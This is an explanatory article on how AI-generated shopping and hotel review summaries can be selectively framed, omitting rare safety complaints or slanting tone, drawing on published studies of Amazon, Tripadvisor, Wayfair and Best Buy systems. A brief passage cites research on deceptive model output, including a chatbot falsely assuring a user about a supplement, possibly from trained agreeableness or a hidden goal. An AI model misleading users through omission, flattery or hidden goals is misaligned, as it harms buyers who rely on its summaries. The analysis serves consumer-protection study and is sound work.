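# Selective framing in AI-generated product summaries, and the safeguards against it

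## What is a selectively framed product summary?

An AI product summary is a short text in which a language model condenses what buyers, the seller, or both have written about a product. (A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow which, and can write fluent prose on request.) The summary often appears above the reviews, so a shopper can read it instead.

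A product summary is selectively framed when its statements are true but their selection and wording make the product seem better or worse than the full evidence supports. For example, a hotel summary is selectively framed if it includes accurate praise for the pool and breakfast but omits that some guests fell ill.

### Where shoppers meet these summaries

Review summaries reached the big shopping sites in 2023. Microsoft added them to its app store that May, according to Tech.co's *Amazon’s New AI Tool Will Change the Way We Read Reviews*. Amazon announced its own on 14 August (Hadero and Ivanova, 2023, *Amazon’s new fake reviews solution*). It first showed some US mobile shoppers a paragraph on the features and opinions that come up often in written reviews, using only reviews from verified purchases. The box opens with "Customers say" and closes with a note that the text comes from customer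 reviews (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *First Impressions*).

Tripadvisor followed in October 2023 with summaries for frequently reviewed hotels, according to Hospitality Today's *Tripadvisor launches AI-powered hotel review summaries* (2023). Apple was testing review summaries in its App Store by March 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.4 to Include AI-Generated Review Summaries in App Store* (2025). Chatbots that aren't part of a shop also summarize reviews. ChatGPT may summarize the likes and dislikes in reviews on public websites, but OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* warns that the company does not verify those reviews. OpenAI also offers a longer buyer's guide, which it presents as a replacement for "comparing, reading, and checking on your own".

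How many people rely on these tools is less clear. More than 400 million customers used Amazon's shopping assistant in the year to October 2026, according to company figures in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). A couple of weeks later, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because someone who would never ask a chatbot for gift ideas can still come across the "Customers say" box on an Amazon page.

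Product summaries draw on two kinds of source, reviews and the seller's own material. Best Buy, the American electronics retailer, condenses thousands of reviews and also has a language model answer shoppers' questions from manuals and vendor-supplied information, according to Google Cloud's *Best Buy*. Amazon has tested short audio summaries that combine both kinds, and lists the product catalogue, customer reviews and the wider web as their sources. Because sellers seldom advertise a product's faults, a summary can be faithful to a seller's description and still be one-sided.

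### The summariser and its operator

A *summariser* consists of a language model and the software that determines which reviews the model receives and in what form.

*RevieWeaver* (Adhikary, Alqudah and Udayashankar, 2025), a paper by Best Buy engineers, describes in unusual detail how a system summarizes product reviews. A language model first extracts up to five features from each review, notes whether the buyer liked or disliked each one, and copies out a short quotation. A second program merges features with similar meanings, such as "easy to use" and "easy setup", and counts the mentions. The model then receives the ten most-mentioned good features and the ten most-mentioned bad ones, with up to ten quotations for each, and writes the summary from these without access to the full reviews.

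The *operator* is the company that runs the summariser and sets its instructions, inputs and goals. Amazon, Best Buy, Tripadvisor and OpenAI are all operators. Operators make many choices that readers don't see. Tripadvisor's engineers Varuni G. and Raja H. (2024) explain in *Revolutionizing Travel Reviews* that they gave GPT-4 a detailed prompt about style, and that each hotel gets a one-word verdict on qualities such as cleanliness ("Immaculate"), which gives the majority view and leaves out the minority's. Booking.com uses three years of reviews and Tripadvisor uses twelve months, the companies told the travel trade outlet PhocusWire, while GetYourGuide designed its summaries to always include the most common criticism. Given identical reviews, these three companies could produce rather different summaries.

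### Three summaries of one kettle

A hypothetical kettle has 1,000 reviews. In 800 of them, the buyer is pleased, mostly because the kettle boils fast, pours well and costs little. Another 195 buyers complain that it is noisy or that the lid sticks. The remaining five report that the plug overheated.

Here is a false summary of those reviews:

> Customers like this kettle. It boils fast and pours well, and nobody reports a fault.

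Here is one that is true but selectively framed:

> Customers like this kettle. It boils fast and pours well, and many call it good value.

And here is a representative one:

> Most customers like this kettle, which boils fast and pours well. About one in five complain of the noise or the lid.

The false summary and the selectively framed one differ only in their last few words. Replacing the lie with a true compliment leaves a shopper with almost the same impression of the kettle.

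A summary can pass or fail three separate tests. It is *supported* if each of its statements is backed by at least one source text. It is *representative* if it gives praise and complaints roughly the weight they have in the sources. The third test is whether it includes the *safety evidence*, which is any reports, warnings or recalls indicating that the product can injure someone or damage property. Here is how the kettle summaries do on each test.

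| Summary | Supported | Representative | Carries the safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | No | No |
| Selectively framed | Yes | No | No |
| Representative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representative, plus "Five report that the plug overheated." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row may come as a surprise. But five reviews are half of one per cent of the total, and a text that weighs every opinion by how many people hold it will give those five next to no room. Being fair to the reviewers as a body does not protect the buyer from the plug. (It works the other way round too. A summary made up of nothing but the five plug reports would be supported, would carry the safety evidence, and would be a very poor guide to what most owners think.)

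A claim in a product summary needs only one review to support it. If one of a thousand buyers calls a kettle quiet and many others complain about the noise, a summary that praises the kettle for being quiet still has a source.

Wording matters as well as selection. The British consumer organisation Which? (2026) found that several reviewers of a hotel in Turkey had reported repeated sexual harassment by male staff. Tripadvisor's summary called the service "friendly" and came no closer to those reports than mentioning lapses "noted by a few". The equivalent for the kettle would be "a few mention that the plug runs warm". That wording alludes to the five reports, but no reader would recognise a hazard in it, so the summary still fails the safety test.

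Companies sometimes use the same words for different things. Human raters at Apple score App Store summaries for "groundedness", which is whether the text faithfully represents the reviews, and for "safety", which is whether it is free of harmful or offensive content. The safety check is reasonable, but the selectively framed kettle summary would get the highest safety score.

### Why fact-checking catches only the false one

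A fact-checker takes each statement in a summary and looks for a source that supports it. "Nobody reports a fault" fails this check because 200 reviews describe one. The selectively framed summary passes because the checker finds hundreds of reviews to support each of its claims about fast boiling, good pouring and good value.

Checking the summary against the reviews won't reveal that the plug was left out, because the summary contains no claim about it to look up. To find the omission, someone has to start from the reviews and decide which of them the summary should have reflected, which requires judging what matters to a buyer.

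Researchers have mostly tested language models for fabrication, which is easier to test for than selective framing. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading output into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which means using technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Selective framing includes both omission and pragmatic distortion. The paper reviews 50 existing benchmarks for deceptive output of all kinds, not just in shopping. All 50 test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none makes it the main subject. A model could therefore do very well on nearly all of these benchmarks and still write summaries like the second kettle example every time.

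### Which omissions mislead

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone doesn't make one misleading. Reviews in the Best Buy engineers' sample averaged about 100 characters, so 1,000 reviews of that length would total roughly 100,000 characters. Apple keeps its summaries to between 100 and 300. Juanjo Rodriguez of the travel data firm Lighthouse told PhocusWire that "it's impossible to be nuanced" in summaries generally.

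An omission misleads when the missing fact would change a reasonable buyer's decision, a standard close to the one consumer law applies. We can test this by adding the fact back and asking whether the buyer might now choose differently. If a few kettles arrived in dented boxes, adding that fact would not change the decision. The noise is a closer call because plenty of people don't mind a loud kettle, but when about a fifth of owners complain of the noise or the lid, a reasonable buyer would at least want to weigh that against the price. Omitting the five reports about the plug clearly meets this standard. They don't prove a defect, and some of those buyers may have had a bad socket, but another kettle costs about the same and most people would rather have that one.

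The length limit doesn't explain the selective framing either. The fullest version in the table, which mentions the plug, is about 155 characters long, half of what Apple allows. Real products have more themes to cover than this kettle does, so space is tighter in practice, but a sentence about a dangerous plug takes up no more room than one about good value.

Operators reply that the reviews are still there. Tripadvisor told Which? that its summaries are not meant to replace individual reviews, and that users can click through to the quotations behind each part. The editor of Which? Travel answered that Tripadvisor had chosen to put the summaries at the top of the page. The link helps a reader who already has a question, but it is much less useful to someone who has just read that a kettle boils fast and pours well, and has no reason to look for reviews about the plug.

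### Accident or design

The slant in the selectively framed summary above could be accidental or deliberate. One shop selling the kettle might tell its summariser to report the three most common themes in the reviews. Those are the speed, the pouring and the price, because each has hundreds of mentions and the 195 complaints are split between the noise and the lid. Another shop might tell its summariser to emphasise whatever makes people buy, and end up printing the same summary word for word.

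Accidental slants do not always favour the seller. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that when several older models summarised Amazon reviews, the most common change of tone was from positive to neutral. Accidental slants can also be avoided. Best Buy's engineers list the unintentional loss of negative opinions among the problems they set out to solve. Their system ranks complaints separately from praise, so the overheating plug would probably reach the model as the third most common complaint. The case is less clear when an operator notices an accidental slant, sees that sales are healthy, and leaves it alone.

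The text alone does not show a reader which of these cases applies. Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that wrongly assures a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with people, or it may be pursuing some goal that the user's false belief serves. The output is the same in each case. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to change the incentives and see whether the output changes, or inspect the process that produced it, neither of which a shopper can do.

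For example, Tripadvisor's summary for the Riu Palace Santa Maria in Cape Verde, one of the hotels Which? looked at, described its cleanliness as "spotless". In March 2026 Which? counted 102 mentions of food poisoning at the hotel. Pasola (2026), in the longer version of the investigation, points out that the number of mentions is not necessarily the number of victims. The hotel group replied that it follows the strictest international hygiene standards. Which? picked its examples, so they cannot show how common such summaries are.

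Tripadvisor told Pasola that its system does not suppress specific comments or favour positive ones, and that serious but relatively rare problems may not register as a dominant theme. This would make the selective framing accidental, which is plausible, and the same thing happened to the plug in the first shop. Pasola also quotes a Tripadvisor executive saying that people who use its AI features bring in two to three times more revenue. The company later said that this figure applied only to a trip-planning tool during testing and was unrelated to the content of summaries, which may well be right too. A guest can click through to some of the quotations behind "spotless", but would also need the company's instructions to the model and the reviews it left out to check Tripadvisor's account.

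## How does a summariser drop complaints when nobody has told it to?

A summariser can lose a complaint at two points. The software that prepares the reviews may discard it before the language model sees it, or the model may omit or soften it while writing. The preparation matters because the model can't report a complaint it never receives.

### One review's path through Amazon's system

Amazon has published only an outline of how its summariser works. Traditional machine-learning programs pick out keywords and score the sentiment towards them, and then a small language model writes the summary paragraph. Amazon's engineers gave this outline in *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025), a post on the blog of AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm. HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, reproduces it on its website. Zhai and Ching's *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (2026) adds some detail from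 press reports and data on Amazon's product pages.

Suppose that one of the five buyers whose kettle plug overheated writes this:

> Boils fast, which I love. But the plug got too hot to touch when I boiled it twice in a row.

The review first has to get through a filter. Amazon's summaries use only verified purchases, and eComEngine (2023), a firm that makes software for Amazon sellers, adds that they use only written reviews from the local store. If our buyer got the kettle as a present, or ordered it from Amazon in another country, the review is excluded. (Shoppers may still find the foreign review further down the page, since Amazon shows reviews from abroad for the same product.) Since 2019, customers have also been able to leave a star rating without any text, and a one-star rating left this way gives the summariser nothing to summarise. The filter has a good purpose, which is to keep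 out fake reviews, but it also removes some genuine complaints.

Next, a program extracts the keywords that come up most often. One of them will match "boils fast", but almost certainly none will match "plug". Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 Amazon products in September 2025 and looked at how many reviews mentioned each keyword on the page. On average, the least-mentioned keyword came up in 2.3% of reviews for products that Amazon itself sold and 3.4% for the rest. These are averages, not a cutoff that Amazon has announced. For a kettle with 1,000 reviews, they would mean 23 and 34 mentions, compared with five for the plug.

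The review itself stays in, however, because it matches the keyword about boiling, and it counts as one more review saying the kettle is fast. A review written to warn people about a hot plug therefore makes the summary very slightly more favourable.

According to Zhai and Ching, reviews that match no keyword have no influence on the summary. They estimated the share of reviews that do match by multiplying the number of keywords by the average mentions per keyword, then dividing by the number of reviews. The estimate was 33% for products sold by Amazon and 45% for others. The true shares are lower, because a review that matches three keywords is counted three times. So for an average product, the summary ignores more than half of the reviews, although some of these may be star ratings without text.

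A summariser is most likely to drop reviews about something unusual. Zhai and Ching also ran a standard clustering program, which groups texts on similar themes, over an archive of older Amazon reviews. Only 42% of the reviews they classed as authentic fell into any group, compared with 50% of those they classed as fake. A review describing a specific problem in one person's kitchen is often unlike any other, so a program that looks for common themes leaves it out.

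The third step is to score sentiment for each keyword, which Amazon marks with a green tick for positive, an orange minus sign for negative, or grey for neutral. According to Zhai and Ching, the system codes each mention as positive or negative and combines the codes into one verdict. This coding ignores severity, so "The lid sticks a bit" and "the lid jammed and I scalded my hand" each count as one negative mention of the lid. It also drops qualifiers such as "when I boiled it twice in a row", which is the detail an owner would most want to know. Depending on where Amazon sets the boundaries between verdicts, which its engineers don't give, a keyword that nearly everyone likes could also get the same green tick as one that a third of buyers complain about.

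The small language model then turns the keywords and their verdicts into a paragraph. If it receives only these, it can't restore the complaint about the plug, and a better model would only improve the writing about fast boiling.

### How rare is too rare?

In *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale*, Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues (2025) describe the system at Wayfair, the American furniture retailer where they work. As at Best Buy, a language model extracts up to five aspects from each review, along with the buyer's view of each. It then merges the less common aspects into broader ones, so "packaging condition" can become part of "delivery". In the data that Wayfair released, this reduced 178,054 distinct aspects to 19,014. A complaint about an overheating plug might well end up under "quality", alongside complaints about wobbly handles and peeling paint.

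The system then keeps the five aspects with the most mentions. Speed, pouring, price, noise and the lid are all mentioned more often than the kettle's plug, so the plug comes sixth and is left out. Neither company set out to hide anything about plugs, but Best Buy lists complaints separately, so its summary would probably have included this one.

Ranking by total mentions also tilts a summary towards praise, because the things people mention most are mostly things they like. Quality is the most common aspect in Wayfair's data, and 90% of its mentions are positive. Among the ten most common aspects, size has the lowest share of positive mentions, at 75%. Complaints therefore tend to appear as a dissenting clause about something that most buyers praise. In Wayfair's sample summary of what seems to be a blender, "some find it a bit loud" appears in the same sentence as the claim that it is well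 worth the money.

Wayfair's system can also miss complaints in two ways that a shopper would be unlikely to guess. When a product has more than 200 reviews, the system gives the model a random sample of 200, weighted towards the common combinations of aspect and sentiment. An unweighted sample of the kettle's 1,000 reviews would miss all five plug reports about one time in three, and a weighted one would probably miss them more often. The system also doesn't rewrite a summary until the number of new reviews reaches 10% of the existing total. If the factory shipped a bad batch of kettles tomorrow, the old summary would stay up until 100 more reviews had come in.

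Boytsov and colleagues asked trained evaluators to check 341 summaries by hand before launch. Of these, 21 omitted one aspect of the product and six omitted more than one, about 8% in total. These counts are approximate because the paper's totals don't quite add up. They may also understate how often complaints were dropped. The check partly tested how well summaries matched the extracted aspects, so a complaint that never became a leading aspect may not have counted as missing.

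Some threshold for the number of mentions is hard to avoid, because one odd review may be a mistake or describe another product entirely. Adhikary and colleagues, the Best Buy engineers, say a faithful summary should not disregard things that only one or two customers mention, yet the worked example in their paper displays only features with three or more mentions. A threshold also removes rare praise along with rare complaints. Seller_fvJ1D7zFUvfBV complained on Amazon's forum for merchants, in *AI reviews are misleading and damaging our brand*, that the summaries highlight negative reviews disproportionately. An Amazon employee replied that in rare cases the highlights don't accurately reflect the reviews.

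Human summarisers leave out minority views as well. Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2021), in *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews*, gathered human-written summaries for more than 31,000 products, which had an average of 320 reviews each, and found that the summaries missed the content of many reviews. A short text can hardly cover 320 reviews. But a human editor can decide that five reports of a hot plug matter more than a hundred remarks about the price. A program that ranks themes by how often they occur cannot make that judgement unless somebody builds it in.

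### What the model changes by itself

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* separates the language model's effect from that of selecting reviews. Each summary in the study condenses a single text, so no complaint can be dropped for being rare among reviews. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

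The *framing-change rate* is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the original:

$$\varphi_{\text{frame}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(f_c^{(i)} \neq f_s^{(i)}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of texts, *f<sub>c</sub>* is the label of the original and *f<sub>s</sub>* is the label of its summary. The symbol 𝟙 is one when the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so the formula counts the mismatches and divides by *n*.

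The other measure concerns position. Many a reviewer starts with what they like and gets to the trouble later, and a summary that leans on the opening will lose the trouble. The researchers cut each original into three equal parts and used a program to calculate how close in meaning the summary was to each part. The *primacy score* is the share of summaries that are closer to the opening third than to the middle third by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match:

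$$\psi_{\text{pri}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(s_b^{(i)} > s_m^{(i)} + 0.05\right)$$

Here *s<sub>b</sub>* is the similarity to the beginning and *s<sub>m</sub>* the similarity to the middle.

The published averages are 26.42% for framing change and 10.12% for primacy. Both pool the reviews with the news interviews, which have little to do with shopping. Averaging the reviews alone gives about 22% and 12%. The models also differ a good deal from one another:

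| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

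The two newest models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, have by far the highest primacy scores and changed the tone of interviews most often, so there is no sign here that newer models do better. But all six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their rates don't show what a leading model would do now. The rates may be closer to what shoppers get, because Amazon uses a small language model for its paragraphs, and the papers from Wayfair and Best Buy both describe systems built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2024.

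The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) breaks down changes in framing by direction for the first four models in its table. The most common change for Amazon reviews, from positive to neutral, affected between 6% and 7% of the summaries from the GPT and Llama models and 21% of those from Phi-3. Across all changes, GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of reviews sound better and 8.1% sound worse. The Llama models were nearly as even, while Phi-3 made 10.7% sound better and 23.8% sound worse. These results do not support press accounts that treat the study as evidence that AI summaries lean positive in general.

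Complaints could still be more likely to be softened than praise. The percentages are shares of all the summaries, and most Amazon reviews are positive, so there is far more praise to tone down than criticism. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 were negative. GPT-3.5 made 76 positive reviews sound less favourable, which would be about one in ten, and 53 negative reviews sound more favourable, which would be more than one in three. The paper doesn't give the real split, so readers can't tell from it whether complaints were at greater risk.

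Neither measure would catch the missing plug, either. The kettle's reviews are positive overall, and so is a summary that doesn't mention the plug. Because the labels match, the summary counts as a success under the framing-change rate.

### What the peer reviewers disputed

The peer reviews of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* are public, along with the researchers' replies from September 2025. One reviewer objected that many texts mix good and bad points, while the method gives each text a single label. Our kettle review, which praises the fast boiling but complains about the hot plug, would have to get one of three labels. The researchers replied that they aimed to capture broad shifts in sentiment, not nuances, and agreed that a finer evaluation was future work.

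In a test of the labels on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the buyer's own star rating 92% of the time. That is decent but may not be high enough. If the labeller erred on 8% of originals and, independently, on 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if every summary kept the tone perfectly, and the lowest rates in the table are also about 15%. The real noise is probably smaller, because a text that is mislabelled will often have a summary that is mislabelled in the same way, and some of the 8% will be reviews whose stars don't match their words. Still, the differences between models are more reliable than the absolute figures.

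Another objection was that changing the emphasis may be reasonable editing. The researchers replied that a summary of a review should keep the writer's judgement, and the area chair, who oversaw the reviewing, largely agreed. But the example in the paper's first version shows that this can be hard to assess. A buyer calls a Samsung tablet fun, light and attractive, complains about the storage, and ends by saying they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so it counts as a framing change. The summary dropped several compliments, but it ended with the return, and many readers would say it captured the main point.

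The primacy score was criticised for ignoring the last third of the text and for its threshold of 0.05, which a reviewer called arbitrary. The researchers conceded that the threshold was a simple heuristic and listed it as a limitation. They said they had left out the ending on purpose, to keep a bias towards openings separate from a bias towards endings, and they added statistical tests showing that the bias towards openings was very unlikely to be due to chance. The bias is small, though. For GPT-3.5 on reviews, the average similarity was 0.848 to the opening, 0.826 to the middle and 0.825 to the end. Some of the bias may be sensible, since people often put their main point first. The area chair similarly remarked of the interviews that there would be no point in summarising a text if every part of it mattered equally.

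The researchers also told a reviewer of the paper that they had picked the 1,000 longest Amazon reviews that would fit, although the paper's first version describes the selection as random. These reviews averaged about 2,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 1,600 words, while the average review in Wayfair's data is 124 characters long. A model has much more opportunity to drop a complaint from a long review than from a short one, so the rates for ordinary reviews could be quite different.

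### Would a person do any better?

One reviewer pointed out that the study has no human comparison, so a rate of 22% might be no worse than what people produce. The researchers agreed but argued that, since nobody could pay people to summarise reviews on such a scale, what matters is whether the machine's errors are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a shop deciding whether to launch a summariser, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether the slant comes from the model or from summarising itself.

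*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 15,499 summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC news articles with the BBC's own summaries. The researchers used votes from three OpenAI models to classify whether each summary pushed a particular interpretation through emphasis, omission or loaded wording, then corrected the totals using 320 summaries labelled by an expert. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often did this more than the BBC's writers. In health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded it. Smaller models often came in below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

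These systems are also old, and they summarised news stories rather than products. "Framing" here means something broader than a change of sentiment, so the rates aren't comparable with those in the table. But comparing the machine and human summaries suggests that a fluent model can add a slant that a human summary of the same article lacks. In one example, the human summary reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold in South Africa as burgers and sausages. The machine summary describes the country as hit by "a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals", which is more dramatic and omits the donkey meat.

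## Do the summaries on real shopping sites favour the product?

Tripadvisor's summaries probably do favour the hotel, at least for some of the worst hotels. Nobody has shown that summaries favour the product on shopping sites in general, and the evidence from Amazon is mixed.

Each site has its own model, instructions and filters, so laboratory tests can't settle the question. Some researchers have therefore collected the summaries that shoppers see and compared them with the reviews underneath. The two largest comparisons cover Tripadvisor and Amazon.

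### 905 hotels on Tripadvisor

Quan and Shen (2026) studied 905 hotels in 21 American cities for *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides for a conference at the US Federal Trade Commission. In November 2025 they collected each hotel's Tripadvisor AI summary and 96,630 reviews from the previous twelve months, about 107 per hotel. Tripadvisor also bases its summaries on twelve months of reviews, so they could compare each summary with roughly the same reviews it was based on.

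They measured tone with VADER, a free program that gives a text a score between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). The *sentiment gap* is the score of the summary minus the average score of the reviews it summarises:

$$\text{sentiment gap} = S_{\text{summary}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{\text{review } i}$$

The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23. Across 905 hotels, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

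The gap was larger for poor hotels, where a traveller would most want a warning. It was about 0.2 for good hotels and up to 0.45 for poor ones, peaking at around 2.5 to 3 stars. Hotels with few reviews also had larger gaps. Quan and Shen suggest that training inclines language models towards positive language, and that this tendency shapes the summary when there are few reviews to draw on. They didn't test this explanation, which would have required changing the model or its instructions and measuring the gap again. They also argue that regulators could treat the gap as a form of deception.

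All of this depends on VADER, so it is worth seeing how the program arrives at a number like 0.94.

### Why a longer text gets a higher score

VADER has a dictionary of about 7,500 words and symbols, each with a value between −4 and +4 based on the ratings of ten people. "Good" is worth 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, part of the program's documentation. VADER adds up the values of the words in a text, with adjustments for things like negation and capital letters. It then converts the total, *s*, into a score with a formula that anyone can read in the published code (Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*):

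$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

Since *s* is a sum and not an average, every extra compliment raises it. The formula then squeezes large totals towards 1. Here is what happens to a text whose only emotional word is "good":

| Times "good" appears | Total (*s*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 19.0 | 0.98 |

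The documentation's examples fit this pattern. A sentence calling VADER smart, handsome and funny scores 0.83 in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*.

Quan and Shen's two averages look rather different next to this table. A score of 0.71 is about what two "goods" earn, and 0.94 is what five or six earn. A guest who pays a hotel two compliments and stops may be just as happy as one who goes on for a page. A summary, on the other hand, has to get through the rooms, the staff, the breakfast and the location, and if guests generally liked all of them it will contain a kind word for each. (Both figures are averages over very different texts, so this is only a rough translation.)

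We can push this further with a kettle that has just ten reviews. Nine buyers each praise one thing about it, in a sentence where the only emotional word is "good", so each review scores 0.44. The tenth buyer calls the lid horrible and scores −0.54. The average is 0.34. Now take this summary:

> Good speed, good spout, good handle, good size, good price, horrible lid.

The total is 5 × 1.9 − 2.5 = 7, and the score is 7/√64, or 0.875. The sentiment gap is therefore 0.53, more than twice what Quan and Shen found, even though the summary hides nothing. If anything, the summary is too negative about the kettle, because the lid gets one mention in six when only one buyer in ten complained about it.

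The score also depends on small wording choices. When a text contains the word "but", VADER halves the value of everything before it and multiplies everything after it by 1.5. If the summary above ended "good price but horrible lid", the total would drop from 7 to 1 and the score from 0.875 to 0.25. The code has no such rule for "however" or "though". Guests who write conversationally probably use "but" a lot, and a summariser with a more polished style could score higher for that reason alone.

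In the vaderSentiment documentation, *About the Scoring* presents the VADER score as a measure for "a given sentence", and *Features and Updates* describes breaking longer texts into sentences first. But Quan and Shen almost certainly scored each summary whole. If they had averaged over sentences, a typical sentence would have needed the equivalent of five or six "goods" to reach 0.94.

The levelling-off could also help to explain why poor hotels had the largest gaps. A text with ten "goods" scores 0.98, and one with eight "goods" and two "horribles" still scores 0.93, so a candid summary of a mediocre hotel can score nearly as high as a glowing summary of an excellent one. The individual reviews are often shorter, and their scores don't cluster near the maximum in the same way, so the gap is larger for the mediocre hotel. Hotels with few reviews also had larger gaps, but the formula gives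 no obvious reason for that.

Quan and Shen repeated their analysis with a different statistical test, with only the latest six months of reviews, and across cities and price tiers. The gap remained each time, but every check used VADER scores, so none could have revealed this problem. They list the reliance on VADER and on a single site among their limitations. Holtz, the conference discussant, asked in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (2026) how well the result would hold up under other measures of sentiment, and thought the claim about AI summaries in general was too broad for one dataset and one summariser.

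Tripadvisor's summaries may still be unbalanced. For the Britannia International in London, Which? found a Tripadvisor summary saying that guests "often praise the clean rooms" and calling the atmosphere "charming". Google's overview of the same hotel mentioned "filthy" conditions and "horrendous" service. Britannia has been the worst-rated chain in the Which? hotel survey for more than ten years, so Quan and Shen would expect a large gap at this hotel. Hand-picked cases like this one make the direction of their result more believable, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the slant at an ordinary hotel.

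### Why fake reviews count for more on Amazon

Some sellers on Amazon refund customers in exchange for a five-star review, and sometimes pay them extra. Zhai and Ching argue that Amazon's summariser gives these reviews more influence than genuine ones, without anyone at Amazon intending it.

The keyword step causes this, because only reviews that mention a common theme count towards the summary. Suppose the seller of a rival kettle buys 100 reviews. Their writers have little to say about it, so they praise its quality, looks and value. Genuine owners write about limescale, the beep, or whether it fits under a caravan tap. The paid reviews concentrate on three themes, while many of the genuine ones are spread across subjects that never become keywords.

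Zhai and Ching checked this against an archive of reviews that earlier researchers had helped to classify. The fake reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the genuine ones, so each had room for more themes. They were also more alike, and their wording was more positive than even genuine five-star reviews. A summary based on them would still pass a fact-check. Zhai and Ching add that a more accurate summariser of the current kind would make the problem worse, because it would be better at finding the themes that fake reviews share.

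Showing that this happens on Amazon today is harder, because nobody knows for certain which reviews are fake. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* that people could tell real product reviews from AI-written fakes only 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and that language models did no better. Zhai and Ching therefore compared groups of products that probably differ in how many fake reviews they have. Products sold by Amazon itself, about 30% of the sample, should have few fake reviews, because earlier research found that Amazon hardly ever buys reviews. Products with a low grade from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, should have more.

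The RateBud group is less suspicious than it sounds. It includes every product graded C or below, but about 70% of them are Cs, which means "Good" on RateBud's scale. The results are much the same when the Cs are moved to the other group. The comparison may also be circular, because RateBud bases its grades partly on the text of the reviews and the pattern of ratings. If repetitive reviews lower a product's grade, products with low grades will tend to have repetitive reviews.

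Zhai and Ching measured the tone of each summary by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict from it how good a shopper would think the product was, in stars. They compared products on the same page of search results, adjusting for category and buyers' ratings. Summaries of products with low RateBud grades scored about 0.1 stars higher than the rest, and summaries of products sold by Amazon scored about 0.07 stars lower. With a second model, designed to predict star ratings from reviews, the differences were about 0.16 and 0.08 stars.

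These effects are small. Amazon shows average ratings to one decimal place, so a tenth of a star is the difference between 4.4 and 4.5.

The best evidence that fake reviews are responsible comes from prices. A seller who refunds the buyer pays far more for a fake review of a $200 coffee machine than of a $20 kettle, so expensive products should have fewer fake reviews. Among products that cost more than $100, the difference between Amazon's own products and everyone else's disappeared. Expensive products differ from cheap ones in many other ways, but any other explanation would also have to explain why the difference disappeared.

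### Did the summaries help those sellers?

Zhai and Ching also tracked daily sales ranks from 2022 to 2024, before and after Amazon launched its summaries in August 2023. A sales rank is a product's position in Amazon's bestseller list, so a lower number is better. Compared with similar products, products with low credibility grades improved their rank by about 20% after the launch, and those sold by Amazon slipped by about 10%. A kettle with a low credibility grade that ranked 10,000th would have moved up to about 8,000th, while one sold by Amazon at the same rank would have moved down to about 11,000th.

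The 20% figure is imprecise, as the standard error in the paper implies a range from about 6% to 33%. It also seems large for a tenth of a star, but it is a change in rank rather than sales, and products in the middle of the list can gain many places by selling a few more units.

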